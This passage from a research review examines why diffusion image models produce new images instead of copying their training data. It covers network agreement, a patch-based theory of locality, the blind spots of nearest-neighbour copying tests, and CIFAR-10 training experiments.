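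Image networks are often too large for a shortage of parameters to explain why they don't copy. Favero and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had about ten parameters for every pixel value in its 16,384 training images, yet it produced no copies until late in training. Bonnaire and colleagues' largest training set had about eight pixel values per parameter, so a shortage of parameters may have helped prevent copying there. They expect each network to have a training-set size above which it never copies, however long it trains.

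### Networks that agree, and networks that see patches

*Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023) found that two networks trained on separate halves of a large image collection learned almost the same function and generated nearly the same images from the same starting noise. It attributes this to the networks' architecture, which leads them to express each image in wave-like patterns adapted to its shapes and shrink the components that are mostly noise. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) supports this account for U-Nets but finds that transformers do not appear to learn such patterns. Transformers also generate new images, so these patterns cannot be the general reason that diffusion models avoid copying their training data.

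Favero and colleagues repeated the comparison throughout training, with two networks trained on separate sets of 2,048 faces. The networks generated nearly identical images until copying began, and then each drifted towards its own training set. Such agreement is strong evidence that the images do not depend on the particular training examples, but it does not show that they are realistic. Some of the faces the networks agreed on were malformed. Similarly, two networks that each learned only the mean and covariance of half the points on a circle would agree almost perfectly, and both would put about 93% of their samples more than 0.05 from the circle. Mirafzali and Marinescu report that a theory of linear denoisers already accounts for much of the agreement between networks.

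A more explicit mechanism comes from *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, by Kamb and Ganguli. A convolutional network with limited reach estimates each pixel from a patch around it (locality) and uses the same weights at every position (translation equivariance). Under these two restrictions, the best possible denoiser still has an exact formula:

estimated pixel = Σ w_P · (centre pixel of patch P).

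The sum runs over the patches at every position in every training image. The weights w_P form a softmax, as in the empirical score, but they are computed from patches instead of whole images. As the noise falls, each part of the picture converges to a training patch, and different parts can converge to patches from different images. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) describes the result as a mosaic of the training data. After Kamb and Ganguli calibrated one quantity for each noise level, the formula predicted the outputs of trained convolutional networks with a median r² of 0.94 to 0.96 on four datasets.

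Locality explains how networks produce good new images, but also one way those images go wrong. Copying patches does not keep the whole picture on the data manifold. Suppose the training set consists of one black and one white picture, each 32 by 32 pixels, and the network processes each pixel separately. Every pixel then turns black or white independently, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible outputs, and only two of them look like the data. Larger, overlapping patches rule out most of these outputs, but they enforce agreement only between neighbouring regions, so a hand can have six fingers even if every patch of it comes from a real hand.

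The locality may come from the data rather than the architecture. Mirafzali and Marinescu describe work by Lukoianov and colleagues (2025), who found that trained networks use local information on natural images and distant information on aligned faces, as expected from the correlations between pixels. Changing those correlations imperceptibly in the training set changed what the networks relied on. For discrete data such as text, *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends Kamb and Ganguli's theory to models whose noise replaces symbols at random. For models that mask symbols, it finds that locality and equivariance are not enough to explain generalisation.

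### What the copying tests miss

Bonnaire et al., Favero et al. and Buchanan et al. all use the one-third rule, which compares a sample's distances to its two nearest training images. A perfect model sometimes fails this test by chance. If the training points are drawn at random and are dense enough, the expected share of false alarms on a k-dimensional manifold is (1/3)^k. This is one third on a circle but only about one in 59,000 on a 10-dimensional manifold, so false alarms hardly matter for images.

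Missed copies matter more. If a training image appears twice, a slightly noisy copy of it is almost equally far from both, so the test does not count it. Displacement off the manifold has a similar effect. Suppose a sample is a copy that has moved a distance δ in a normal direction, and the next training point is a distance d from the original. The test counts the sample as a copy only if

δ < d/√8 ≈ 0.35d.

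With 50,000 training points on the 10-dimensional manifold of the earlier example, d is about 1.25, so a displacement of 0.44 is enough for a copy to go undetected. In 3,072 dimensions, leftover noise of variance 0.00006 produces that displacement. A model may therefore generate many slightly noisy copies even when its measured copying rate is zero.

Marion and Wu compare images by the features that another network extracts from them, which can reduce this sensitivity to noise. But Buchanan and colleagues object that the definition of copying then depends on how those features relate to the images, and that this relation is poorly understood.

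Papers also date the start of copying differently. Marion and Wu use the step at which the test loss separates from the training loss. Bonnaire and colleagues found that this separation consistently occurs before the first copies appear, because a network has to overfit for a while before its samples reproduce training images.

### Marion and Wu's runs on CIFAR-10

Marion and Wu trained U-Nets on subsets of CIFAR-10, varying four settings one at a time. They recorded when copying began and measured how closely the samples matched the data before then, using a version of the Wasserstein distance between image features.

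| Change | Start of copying | Best match before copying |
|---|---|---|
| More training images (2,048 to 16,384) | Later, in proportion to N | Better |
| Larger network (3 to 201 million parameters) | Earlier | Better |
| Larger batch (16 to 128 images) | Earlier, in inverse proportion | Worse |
| Larger learning rate (0.00001 to 0.0004) | Later, for the same steps × learning rate | Better |

The second row is a problem for any explanation based only on the ratio of parameters to training images. If only that ratio mattered, a larger network should behave like one trained on fewer images. The larger network did start copying sooner, but before that its samples were better rather than worse. The last row agrees in direction with the theorem of Wu and colleagues, but the theorem describes where training can settle, and the improvement appeared long before training settled.

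The samples' distances to the training set and to the test set stayed almost identical throughout training, even as the network went from generating new images to copying. These distances can differ by at most the distance between the two sets, which is small. Favero and colleagues, who used all of CIFAR-10 as the reference, did see the FID rise after copying began. But copying alone need not cause such a rise, because a full set of copies scores as well as the same number of new images.

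These distances fell, rose and fell again for both the training and the test images, whereas Marion and Wu had expected them to fall until copying began and then rise. During the rise, the network had a low training loss but generated a distribution far from the data. The second fall may partly reflect copying, but copying does not explain the rise. Marion and Wu suspected that the network learns different noise levels at different speeds, but found no such pattern when they separated the loss by noise level. They saw no second fall on ImageNet, although they point to a similar curve in Bonnaire and colleagues' results for 1,024 faces.

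### Is the absence of copying explained?

Marion and Wu think it is largely explained why large models don't copy their training images. Copying starts after a training time proportional to the number of images, N, and for a large training set that time is longer than any reasonable training run. At 300 steps per image, 100 million images would need 30 billion steps, although that rate comes from a small network with a slow optimiser. Marion and Wu argue that researchers should now ask what networks learn before copying begins, and how that produces realistic images.

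Mirafzali and Marinescu are more cautious, writing that no single explanation yet predicts when a given model will memorise and listing this as an open problem. Large models do reproduce some training images, and Favero and colleagues' kernel argument suggests one reason. An image that appears 100 times in the training set carries 100/N of the loss instead of 1/N, so a network could learn to copy it up to 100 times sooner. A linear law for typical images therefore does not rule out early copying of duplicated ones, which the nearest-neighbour test also tends to miss.

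Two accounts partly answer the question that Marion and Wu would ask instead. In Favero and colleagues' grammar, networks learn local rules first and global ones only with enough examples. In Kamb and Ganguli's theory, they learn which patches occur and which fit together. Both accounts predict new samples that are locally right but can be wrong as a whole. Neither predicts the rise in distance that Marion and Wu observed while the training loss was low.
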